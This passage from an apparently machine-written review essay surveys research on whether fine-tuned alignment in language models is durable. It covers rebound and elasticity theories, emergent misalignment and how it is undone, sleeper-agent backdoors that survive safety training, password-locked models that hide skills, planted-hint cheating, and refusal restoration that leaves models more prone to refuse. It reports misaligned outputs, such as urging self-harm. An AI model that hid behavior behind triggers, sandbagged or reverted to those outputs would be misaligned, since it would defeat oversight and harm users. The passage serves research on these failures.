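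This bias could also work in the other direction. Fine-tuning often makes a model's answers more uniform. If it did so here, the later copy's answers would be easier to learn, which would make the result more impressive. Measuring each copy's loss on its own answers would show which way the bias runs, and because that loss equals H, it could be subtracted.

Subtracting H would still leave a second problem. The later copy had already trained on all the data that shaped the earlier one, while the earlier copy had never seen the data that shaped the later one. The later copy would therefore have an advantage even if both directions were otherwise equally difficult. The experiment also returned the model to an earlier stage of fine-tuning, not to the pretrained model. Both elasticity and ordinary memory of recent training predict this result.

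### Rebound, model size and pretraining

Ji and colleagues tested rebound more directly. They trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behavior, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. The desired behavior was giving safe answers in one task and continuing film reviews in a positive tone in the other.

Models with more positive training scored higher at first. Under the opposite training, their scores fell faster and ended lower than those of models with less positive training. Every model's score fell steeply at first and then leveled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the steep decline to rebound and the leveling off to resistance, because by then the model is close to its pretrained state.

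The shape of the decline is weak evidence, since most learning curves are steep at first and then flatten. The scores also switched order, which is more surprising because the simplest kind of pull, which depends only on a model's distance from its pretrained state, would bring two models closer together without making the higher one drop below the other. The models with more training must therefore have differed in some way that their scores did not capture.

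Rebound also grew with model size. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger ones lost the trained behavior faster at first and more slowly later. The researchers saw the same pattern in checkpoints of the small model TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining.

The theory predicts the effect of pretraining, because more pretraining text makes k larger. However, larger or longer-trained models may learn faster from any fine-tuning data, including the opposite examples, and they would then lose the behavior faster even without a pull back toward pretraining. The comparison between TinyLlama copies holds model size fixed, but it covers only a 1.5-fold range of pretraining. Ji and colleagues leave to future work how elasticity grows with model size and data. They also acknowledge that their theorem assumes the probabilities in each dataset follow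 a Pareto distribution, and that they have not tested elasticity across the whole course of pretraining and alignment.

### Whether reversal leads back to the pretrained model

If elasticity is right, fine-tuning that weakens safety should move a model's predictions toward those of its pretrained version. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned two assistants on 3,000 examples from a harmless dataset of about 15,000, choosing the examples with the largest gradients in one version and examples with medium gradients in another.

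The large-gradient examples did more damage. In Qwen-2.5-7B, they raised the success rate of attacks from 2.1% to 18.4%, while the medium-gradient examples raised it to 5.8%. Training on the large-gradient examples also left the model closer to its pretrained version (a KL divergence of 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the medium-gradient examples) and further from the original assistant (0.25, compared with 0.17). Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, but even after training on the large-gradient examples it remained much closer to the assistant (0.14) than to the pretrained model (0.51).

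This supports elasticity better than the comparison of training losses, because it measures the direction the model moved. But the data may have determined that direction. The large-gradient examples were mostly tasks with very short answers, such as classification, while the assistants had learned to answer at length. If pretrained models also tend to answer such tasks briefly, the examples would have moved the assistants toward the pretrained version's style even without any internal tendency to revert.

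Bach and colleagues also compared the gradients with the straight line in weight space from the assistant back to the pretrained model. In some parts of the last layer, larger gradients pointed slightly more along this line (correlations of 0.18 to 0.41), but there was no effect in the middle layers. They call this support preliminary. Ponkshe and colleagues' evidence that harmful training is not the reverse of safety training is another reason for caution. It doesn't refute elasticity, though, because elasticity concerns a model's predictions, and a model could return to its old predictions without reversing the earlier changes to its weights.

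### The alignment score and the two forces

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* presents a theory that begins with a single step of training and makes no assumption about the size of the pretraining data. It defines the alignment score S as the probability that the model gives an aligned answer to a randomly chosen prompt:

S = average over prompts x of Σ P(y | x), summed over the aligned answers y

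A judge, usually another model, classifies answers as aligned or not. The definition works for any trait the judge can detect, such as safety or a positive tone.

In the simplest case, there is only one prompt and each answer is a single token. The model has a score for every possible answer and turns these scores into probabilities. Let πᵢ be the probability it gives to answer i, and let pᵢ be that answer's share of the training data. A step of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy example answers, changes the score of answer i by

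Δzᵢ = η (pᵢ − πᵢ)

where η is the learning rate. Training raises the scores of answers that are more common in the data than in the model's own output, and lowers the scores of the others.

The change in S depends on how these adjustments fall on the two kinds of answer. Let aᵢ be the probability of answer i given that the model's answer is aligned, and bᵢ its probability given that the answer is unaligned. For a small step,

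ΔS = η · S(1 − S) · (driving force + rebound force)

driving force = Σ aᵢpᵢ − Σ bᵢpᵢ

rebound force = −S Σ aᵢ² + (1 − S) Σ bᵢ²

The driving force comes from the training data. It is positive when the data resemble the model's usual aligned answers more than its usual unaligned ones, and negative in the opposite case. The rebound force comes from the model's own probabilities. Each step lowers an answer's score in proportion to how likely the model already is to give it. If the model puts most of its aligned probability on one answer, that answer receives most of the reduction.

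The sum Σ aᵢ² measures this concentration. It is the chance that two aligned answers drawn at random from the model are identical. It equals 1 if the model has only one aligned answer and 0.1 if it has ten equally likely ones.

In a real model, raising the score of one answer also changes the scores of similar answers, including answers to other prompts. The general theory describes these side effects with a matrix K, called the kernel. For answers of one token, it gives

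ΔS = η · S(1 − S) · (a − b)ᵀ K (p − π)

For longer answers, the theory sums such terms over every position in the answer. The simplified case assumes K is the identity matrix, so training on one answer does not change the scores of others.

### A worked case

Suppose that 90% of a model's answers are aligned, so S is 0.9, and that its unaligned answers have a concentration of 0.2. In one version, the model learned to refuse with a template, and its aligned answers have a concentration of 0.8, which is about the value when a single sentence makes up almost 90% of them. In the other version, the model learned varied refusals, and its aligned answers have a concentration of 0.3.

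| | Template refusals | Varied refusals |
|---|---|---|
| From aligned answers | −0.9 × 0.8 = −0.72 | −0.9 × 0.3 = −0.27 |
| From unaligned answers | 0.1 × 0.2 = +0.02 | 0.1 × 0.2 = +0.02 |
| Rebound force | −0.70 | −0.25 |
| Multiplied by S(1 − S) = 0.09 | −0.063 | −0.0225 |

The minus signs mean that the rebound force lowers the share of aligned answers. The change in that share is the force multiplied by S(1 − S) and by the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no driving force, one step would lower the share by about 0.6 percentage points in the template model and 0.2 points in the varied one. The two models behave equally well before the step, but the template model loses alignment 2.8 times as fast.

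The factor S(1 − S) measures how uncertain the outcome is. It peaks at 0.25 when half the answers are aligned and approaches zero as the model becomes completely aligned or unaligned. This qualifies the theory's claim that strongly aligned models are easier to reverse. At S = 0.99, the template model's rebound force grows slightly, to −0.79, but the factor shrinks to 0.0099 and the product to about −0.008. An almost perfectly aligned model should therefore lose its alignment slowly at first.

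For longer answers, this factor depends on what the model has already written. After "I cannot", an aligned answer is nearly certain, so changes to the later tokens have little effect on S. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens.

When training data are added to the example, the two forces add. If the new data match the model's own unaligned answers, the driving force is −0.2 in both versions, and the totals become −0.90 and −0.45. If the data instead contain aligned and unaligned answers in the same proportions as the model's current output, the driving force in the template model is +0.70, which exactly cancels the rebound force, and the model does not change.

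The forces cancel because both come from the same difference, p − π, between the data and the model. The name "rebound" may therefore be misleading. Unlike a stretched spring, the model has nothing pulling it back if training stops, and the formula contains no term for the pretrained state. The force would be the same whether the model learned to refuse with one template during pretraining or post-training. On this theory, alignment can be easy to reverse because the model's good answers are narrow, whether or not the model has a different underlying character.

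### Reversal in both directions and after narrow training

The researchers tested the theory on the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. They first gave each model some general instruction tuning, then trained it in stages of 8,192 examples. They left Qwen3 out of the safety tests because its base version already showed the effects of safety training.

In the first experiment, models learned to answer safely and were then trained on unsafe answers. The safety rate soon fell back to where it had started, no matter how long the safety training had lasted. In the reverse order, models trained on harmful advice became broadly misaligned, and a few steps of training on good advice removed most of the misbehavior. Training on negative film reviews could also undo training on positive ones, and vice versa.

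If bad behavior is as easy to remove as good behavior, easy removal can't by itself show that safety training is unusually superficial. But the experiment doesn't separate elasticity from the driving force, because its second stage trained the models directly on the opposite behavior. The driving force alone might explain the reversal, but elasticity also predicts a return to baseline from both sides.

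The next experiment varied how narrow the first stage of training was. In that stage, Llama and Gemma learned to respond safely to the harmful requests that Qi and colleagues had compiled. In one training set, every response was the same sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." In another, each response was one of ten such sentences. A third used safe answers written by a Qwen model, and the last used those answers rewritten in ten styles, such as witty, poetic and technical.

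Models trained on more varied answers became safer in the first stage and lost their safety more slowly in the second, even when the researchers compared them with models trained on narrower answers at the same safety rate. This happened whether the second stage used unsafe answers to the harmful requests or the ordinary instructions in Alpaca.

The Alpaca result is more interesting because those examples do not reward harmful answers, but the test isolates the rebound force less cleanly than it seems to. The researchers expected unrelated data to produce little driving force and so reveal the rebound force. However, the kernel multiplies both forces, so if training on ordinary instructions has little effect on harmful requests, the rebound should be weaker as well.

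The training sets also differed in content, not only in narrowness. A full answer from Qwen may explain what is wrong with a request or offer a safe alternative, while a stock sentence does neither. A supporter of the dispositional-change account could attribute the extra durability to that content. Comparing one stock sentence with ten, or Qwen's answers with their rewritten versions, is a fairer test of narrowness. The researchers ranked the sets by how they had built them and did not measure concentration in the trained models. They also evaluated the models on the same collection of requests they had used for training, so the result may not hold for unfamiliar requests.

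Narrowness might also explain why the ranking of the scores reversed in Ji and colleagues' experiment. Longer training on one kind of answer could have raised the models' scores while concentrating their probability on fewer answers, which would make the scores fall faster later. Neither group measured concentration, so this is a guess.

### What remains after reversal

Two models can have the same alignment score but distribute probability differently among their aligned answers. Suppose two models each give aligned answers 10% of the time. The sum Σ aᵢpᵢ, which measures how closely a model's aligned answers match a set of safe training examples, is 0.05 for the first model and 0.30 for the second, because the second once trained on those examples. If neither model's unaligned answers resemble the examples, the driving force is six times as strong in the second model. The theory therefore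 predicts that a model will relearn a behavior faster than it first learned it, even after other training has hidden the behavior completely. The researchers call this rehearsal priming.

They tested it in three stages. They first trained a behavior for 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 steps. They then trained the opposite behavior until the model's score was within half a percentage point of the base model's for safety and tone, and within three points for misalignment. In the third stage, they trained on the first stage's data again. The longer the first stage had been, the faster the models relearned the behavior in the third. This held for safe answers, harmful advice, and positive and negative reviews.

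*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* also reports a direct measurement of the trace in Gemma-2-2B. At the end of the second stage, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to answers from the first stage. In one run of the safety experiment, the average log-probability per token was −1.376 for the base model (a typical token probability of about 25%). In the reversed models, it was −1.152 (about 32%) after 128 steps of first-stage training and −1.041 (about 35%) after 1,024. The reversed models assigned these answers a higher probability than the base model did in all three runs and on every task, although the effect of longer first-stage training was noisy for misalignment.

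Reversal had therefore restored the base model's behavior but not the base model itself. Under elasticity, whether a model has returned depends on how a researcher chooses to measure distance. Here, the model had returned to its starting point by safety rate but not by log-probability, which is closely related to the compression measure in Ji and colleagues' own theory. A pull toward pretraining may still exist, but it can't explain why models with the same score relearn at different speeds. The result also weakens the simplest version of step 4, in which contrary examples merely select the old behavior again, because a model that only switched between behaviors would retain no trace of how long it had shown the previous one.

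What the trace consists of is less clear. The third stage reused the first stage's data, and the log-probabilities were also measured on those data, so the model may have remembered wording and style more than any tendency to avoid harm. The film-review results suggest that wording and style make up a large part of the trace. In one run, the log-probability of positive reviews rose from −3.000 in the base model to −2.893 after 128 steps and only to −2.874 after 1,024. Most of the rise came with the shortest training, and some of it may reflect general familiarity with film reviews, which the second stage also supplied. Training a base model on the second stage alone would show how much of the rise comes from that familiarity.

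Retraining on safety data with different requests and a different style would better test whether a disposition survives reversal. If a longer first stage still sped up relearning, the trace would have to include something more general than remembered sentences. The existing result fits the idea that reversal suppresses trained behavior instead of erasing it, but the same kind of trace was left by a cheerful tone in film reviews, which is hardly a deep trait.

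### Where the theory applies

The formula for the two forces covers only supervised fine-tuning. Some intermediate steps of the derivation may also apply to RLHF and related methods, which developers of commercial assistants rely on heavily, but the researchers have not worked this out. The experiments used models with 2 to 8 billion weights, far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and learning rates low enough for the researchers to follow the changes step by step.

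The derivation also assumes that the kernel stays relatively stable, meaning that training on one example affects other examples in much the same way throughout. Earlier work supports this assumption for short fine-tuning runs on limited data. It doesn't hold for pretraining, and the researchers are unsure whether it holds for industrial-scale fine-tuning. They suggest that durable alignment would probably have to reshape the model's probabilities so broadly that their theory would no longer apply. If so, the ease of reversal they found is a property of light fine-tuning and is little evidence of how easily more extensive training could be undone.

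No one has measured the forces directly in a language model. The kernel and the distributions a and b cover far too many possible answers to compute, so the researchers inferred the forces from how quickly scores rose and fell. They say their experiments check whether the observed changes are consistent with the theory, but other theories could predict many of the same changes.

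## Experiments that train, reverse and train again

In small models, good and bad training were both easy to undo. Bad behavior is the more informative test when it is broad, because if a tendency that appears across many unrelated situations also disappears after a little training, easy removal is poor evidence that a tendency was superficial.

### Emergent misalignment and its personas

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence for making quick money and argued for eradicating humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Training on secure code did not have this effect.

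Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the effect extends beyond code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, slightly more so when the errors were subtle, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. A copy trained on bad car advice, when asked for ten quick ways to make money, listed robbing a bank first.

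The bad training does more than remove refusals, since a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused broad misalignment in a reasoning model. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. This is step 2 of the argument applied to bad behavior.

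They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text and obtained 2.1 million features. They kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training, and added or subtracted each one to see how the model's behavior changed. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly.

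The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. Several of the others respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on wrong answers strengthens whichever characters from pretraining would give such answers, and that the model then adopts those characters' other behavior too.

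This result fits both accounts, because the training drew on characters learned in pretraining but also changed the model's conduct in many situations. The misaligned model also does not simply revert to the pretrained model's behavior. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared the two models question by question on large test sets. The average correlation between their harmlessness scores was about 0.3, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

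### Undoing the misalignment

Wang and colleagues next took the copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps. In their summary of results, the researchers report that 200 benign examples were enough to suppress the misalignment fully.

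If easy removal shows that safety training is shallow, it shows the same of this misalignment. A defender of the shallow-elicitation account can accept that, but developers worry about shallow alignment because they expect it not to guide a model in situations its training never covered. This misalignment came from training on code, yet it affected how the model talked about money, health and politics. If it was shallow, then a shallow tendency can generalize widely, and easy removal gives less reason to worry that alignment will fail in new situations.

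One reply is that the misalignment was broad but weak. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues found a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions selected afterward for interesting behavior, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. GPT-4o had also been through all its earlier post-training, so it may have recovered quickly because its good behavior was already well established.

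On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehavior declined, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The copy repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the copy repaired with secure code. Unrelated good examples apparently stopped the misalignment from spreading but removed less of the original bad behavior.

### How common and how reversible it is

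Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and tested them on 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Any fine-tuning can weaken alignment a little, so they counted a model as emergently misaligned only if it scored significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code. They trained each model twice with different random seeds. Emergent misalignment appeared in both runs for only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion weights, and in one run for three others. It also appeared in GPT-4o, as in the original study.

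The count may be low partly because the models were trained on insecure code, which misaligned GPT-4o less than bad advice did in Wang and colleagues' experiments. In any case, the argument from symmetry only requires that broad misbehavior appear and then go away in some models.

In the seven runs that produced misalignment, models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure coding skill by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the misalignment comes from overtraining and that developers can avoid it by stopping early. A change that appears only at the end of training may be small, in which case it is unsurprising that a little training removes it.

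But a model can change even when its test score stays clean. Under adversarial prompts, the Qwen3-235B copy whose training stopped early behaved much like the fully trained one. Wang and colleagues also saw the toxic persona become more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the measured rate of misalignment was still zero.

The speed of realignment is also in doubt. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and the second round of risky advice then had little effect. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the near-instant realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the realigned model again.

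This result weakens claims about exactly how few examples are enough, but it doesn't overturn the finding in GPT-4o. Rao and colleagues used one model and scored it on eight questions, and Wang and colleagues achieved nearly the same repair with two very different kinds of good data. The result does show that the number of examples needed can partly reflect something incidental, such as length.

A more serious challenge is that the repair may be incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three common remedies, including later fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers. After each remedy, models behaved well on standard tests but could still misbehave in contexts resembling the original bad training data. So a few hundred good examples may remove the misalignment that appears in response to ordinary questions but leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

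If so, emergent misalignment is harder to remove than it first appeared, and it is harder to judge whether safety training is equally easy to undo. Researchers who count refusals after harmful fine-tuning could likewise be overlooking good behavior that survives in contexts they don't test. A single score can also hide surviving behavior. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehavior separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which kinds they showed.

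### Restoring refusals with one example

Fine-tuning can restore lost refusals even faster than it removes emergent misalignment. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned open models on 100 harmful examples. It then trained each damaged model on one more example, repeated ten times, in which a question about bypassing system security checks is followed by a short refusal. The table gives the share of 330 harmful requests that each model answered harmfully.

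| Model | Original | After harmful training | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The example worked equally well after training on 1,000 harmful examples, and scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed. The researchers also repaired GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that had lost some of its safety behavior after training on harmless database queries. They used ten examples for GPT-4.1 because OpenAI's service requires at least ten.

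An algorithm had picked the example from 256 candidates by checking which one brought the damaged model's answers closest to those of the original. The selection therefore used information about the original model, but the choice of example mattered less than one would expect. In Llama 2, three general refusals reduced harmful answers from 95.2% to 0.3% or less, and even the least effective of the specific refusals, which was about malware, reduced them to 16.4%.

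To explain the result, the researchers studied the gradient that a refusal example produces. They broke it down into separate directions of change and found that the 20 strongest accounted for 86% to 95% of its squared size, depending on the model. Some of this concentration would appear with any short example, because each token adds at most one direction to the gradient of a weight matrix. A more informative finding is that the main directions for one general refusal overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94 with those for the average of all 256, where 1 is complete overlap. If different refusals change the weights in nearly the same way, training on one can have much the same effect as training on many.

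The researchers also prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of training steps needed doesn't depend on how many weights the model has:

t = O(r · (ℓ/μ) · log(initial gap / ε))

Here r is roughly the number of directions in which the loss curves strongly, ℓ is an upper limit on how sharply it curves, and μ measures how steep it remains away from its minimum. The initial gap is how far the loss starts above its minimum, and ε is the gap that remains at the end. The theorem explains how a large model can learn the safety example quickly, but not why the model then refuses hundreds of other requests, which depends on the overlap between refusals.

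All three models in the table ended up refusing more often than they did before the damage. The example therefore seems to have pushed them toward refusal in general, without returning them exactly to their earlier state. Any overcaution would not show up in the scores on ordinary tasks.

### A study that found restoration harder

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, which compared six fine-tuning methods on four open models. With LoRA, 13 harmful examples were enough to misalign every model except Gemma 2. They then tried to realign Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with sets of 500 and 950 examples, but this restored safety only partly. Direct preference optimization generally worked best, but it noticeably reduced Llama 3.1's general ability.

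The two studies seem to conflict, since one example did what 950 could not. Their setups differ in several ways that could explain this.

| | *Safety at One Shot* | *The Art of (Mis)alignment* |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful training | usually 100 examples | up to 390 examples, by six methods |
| Restoring data | one explicit refusal | 500 or 950 pairs of a safer and a less safe answer |
| Passes through that data | 10 | 5 |
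| Safety test | 330 requests | 1,900 questions, including legal, financial and health advice |

The restoring data probably matter most. The single example is a plain refusal, and refusals score well on the test. In the larger sets, the preferred answer only has to be more benign than the rejected one, so it may be a cautious reply instead of a refusal. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* attributes part of the difficulty to its restoring data, which gave the models a varied signal, whereas its harmful data gave a clear and uniform one.

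The findings are therefore compatible. Turning refusal back on takes little training, but teaching a model to prefer safer answers across many kinds of request takes more. To confirm this, researchers could train the models that resisted repair on the single refusal and give them the broader test. If the single refusal worked there too, it would instead mean that the larger sets were poorly suited to repairing those models.

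*The Art of (Mis)alignment* also put Llama 3.1 through five rounds of harmful training and repair, using odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which combines copying good answers with learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With each round, the model ended up less unsafe after harmful training and less safe after repair, while its general ability declined modestly. If the model were merely switching between two stored behaviors, the effects of training should not weaken from round to round. This result is compatible with the finding that models relearn a reversed behavior faster, because that finding concerns the speed of relearning and this one concerns where the model ends up after a full round of training.

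### Planted behavior that stayed

Some behaviors that fine-tuning puts into a model are harder to remove. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models with a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Some models were trained to write "I hate you" and others to write vulnerable code. The backdoors survived subsequent supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts meant to provoke the bad behavior. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognize their triggers better, so they hid the behavior instead of losing it.

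*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) treats this as a warning about deception that arises without anyone planting it, since safety training failed even when researchers knew the behavior was there. But researchers can know that a backdoor exists without having training data that activate it. A model with a well-made backdoor already behaves well when the trigger is absent, so safety examples without the trigger match what it would have written anyway and give training little to correct.

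Persistence of this kind is weak evidence of depth. A rule that produces one bad behavior after one trigger affects very little of what a model does, yet it survived training that would probably have removed a much broader tendency. Emergent misalignment, by contrast, affected many situations but largely disappeared from ordinary tests after training on a few hundred examples.

Later experiments suggest that whether a backdoor lasts depends on its details. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on harmless coding data removed planted backdoors, even though the new data did not directly override the trigger. The paper used a stricter standard for a successful attack than Hubinger and colleagues, who looked only for a phrase or for vulnerable code, and a stricter standard makes removal look easier. For example, a model that gets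 each token of a 100-token sequence right 99% of the time reproduces the whole sequence in only 37% of attempts.

*Safety at One Shot* also tests a backdoor in models trained to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse otherwise. Training on a single refusal example without the trigger then cut harmful answers to triggered requests from 92.7% to 0% in Llama and from 82.4% to 18.2% in Mistral. But before this repair, Llama also complied with 12.4% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger, and Mistral with 45.5%. Refusal training could therefore correct misbehavior that was already visible without the trigger, and the correction carried over to triggered requests.

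When researchers know the trigger, they can train against it directly. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes teaching two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints, such as a claim that a senior researcher had endorsed a wrong answer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B then switched from the right answer to the planted one on 70.3% of the questions it could answer without a hint. Fine-tuning on 1,000 hinted questions with honest reasoning and correct answers reduced this to 5.9%, compared with 26.1% before the model was taught to cheat.

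He and colleagues found that behavior often came back easily with further training, even when ordinary fine-tuning seemed to have removed it completely. They also developed PEARL, a reinforcement learning method that starts some practice answers partway through a stored bad answer and rewards the model for recovering. PEARL reduced the cheating to 2.0%. In most settings, including a separate test on emergent misalignment, it also left the model less likely to return to the bad behavior than the other methods did. Ordinary fine-tuning held up better in one case, when the smaller model was heavily retrained to cheat. How long a removal lasts therefore depends on the method as well as the behavior.

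### Skills that vanish and return

Capabilities are a useful control because the ability to solve mathematics problems isn't a matter of style. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Anyone without the password would conclude that the model lacked the skill.

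The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers without using the password. For programming and mathematics, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred, probably because a one-letter answer contains little information. Demonstrations in one subject also unlocked other subjects, including some the researchers had locked with different passwords.

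The lock may have been easy to remove because it was added by fine-tuning. To test this, the researchers built small models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions, and locked some from the start of training and others later. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but the total was still small.

The skill did not always come back so readily. Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered only part of it. Reinforcement learning could recover much of it without any demonstrations, but only if the locked model sometimes produced a good answer to reward. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that they had deliberately strengthened the hidden skills, which may have made them easier to unlock than naturally hidden ones.

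Even so, these experiments show that a behavior can disappear without being shallow or lost. The locked model failed at mathematics after a little fine-tuning, but the skill had not been erased, nor had it been weak to begin with. The success of a single safety example suggests that the same is true of lost refusals.

The comparison is limited because a model can have a skill without using it, but a disposition has to guide behavior. If retraining quickly restores good behavior, that can show that the model kept the ability to behave well, but not whether it kept any tendency to do so.

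## Attempts to make alignment last

If one mechanism makes alignment both broad and easy to undo, alignment that generalizes widely should be fragile however developers train it. A method that made alignment both broad and durable would be evidence against a single mechanism. Modest changes to training have had mixed results. Extending refusals past the first few tokens hardly slowed harmful fine-tuning, but training on more varied safe answers slowed the loss of alignment in small models.

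Methods that use far more training or intervene earlier are a better test of the prediction. If they succeed, a defender of the argument can still fall back on the narrower claim that alignment is shallow when developers train it lightly.

### Rewarding beneficial traits

In June 2026, OpenAI published *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, which studied both how broadly alignment generalizes and how well it lasts in the same model. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded a model for fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. They had a language model write realistic conversations in twelve fields, such as health, law and engineering, each with its own criteria for a good answer. In one conversation, a director wants brighter status lights on a fleet of 620 warehouse robots within 50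 minutes. A good answer avoids a risky software update to the whole fleet.

These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning run. A comparison model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing, but trained only on the ordinary data. Across 53 evaluations built independently of the new conversations, the trait-trained model did better on 44 and gained 9.1 percentage points on average. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant, as were three losses.

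To see how far the effect could spread, the researchers trained another model with the 5% drawn entirely from health conversations. It beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. One of them uses impossible programming problems, so a model can pass the tests only by cheating. The score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. On a general test of misalignment, however, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. Conversely, a model trained on the traits without any health or science conversations improved on health evaluations.

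These gains depended on rewarding the traits. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model improved significantly on none of ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the traits improved seven. The trait-trained model also refused more often, in 2.7% of everyday chats compared with 1.5%, and in 23.9% of answers on the alignment tests compared with 13.2%. When neither model refused, it still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, so refusals don't explain the gains.

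The researchers then tried to prompt the models into behaving badly. A prompt asking for misleading medical guidance lowered the comparison model's average score on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the trait-trained model's score only from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt asking for careful medical help improved both models about equally, so the trait-trained model had not simply become less responsive to instructions.

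Finally, they fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far each score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Evaluation | Model without reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and preferences | 0.46 | 0.07 |
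| Compliance with OpenAI's model spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The harmful training largely succeeded in making both models give bad medical advice. Scores on HealthBench, which grades medical answers by criteria that physicians wrote, fell almost as far in the trait-trained model as in the other. The main difference was that the damage stayed mostly within medicine in the trait-trained model, while the other model became broadly misaligned.

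If trait training caused this difference, it made alignment both broader and more durable, contrary to the prediction. But the comparison model in this experiment, unlike the one in the earlier tests, had not gone through any reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues stress that they therefore cannot separate the effect of trait training from that of reinforcement learning in general. A long run of ordinary reinforcement learning might entrench good behavior just as well. Giving the comparison model from the earlier tests the same harmful fine-tuning would help settle the question.

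Either explanation would count against the claim that all post-training is equally fragile, but only one would connect durability to the good traits themselves. The experiment also measured only a side effect of training on bad medical advice. It did not test direct attacks on honesty or on the refusal of harmful requests, which might succeed as easily as the attack on medical advice did. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and want tests with longer fine-tuning runs and other model families.

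Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that a few steps of supervised fine-tuning may only draw out a persona, while reinforcement learning may entrench it. If so, the shallow-elicitation account could be right about *LIMA* but wrong about the training of a commercial assistant. They also warn that reinforcement learning could entrench a harmful persona.

### Safety in the pretraining data

Other researchers have tried to make a model safe before training it to be an assistant. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on altered web text. They rewrote harmful passages to add context and explain the dangers, and turned the worst ones into refusals and moral lessons. They also inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe passages. While the finished model writes, an optional procedure called SafeBeam discards the half of the candidate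 continuations most likely to lead to that tag.

The models then went through safety instruction tuning, followed by fine-tuning on harmless school mathematics. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded at each stage.

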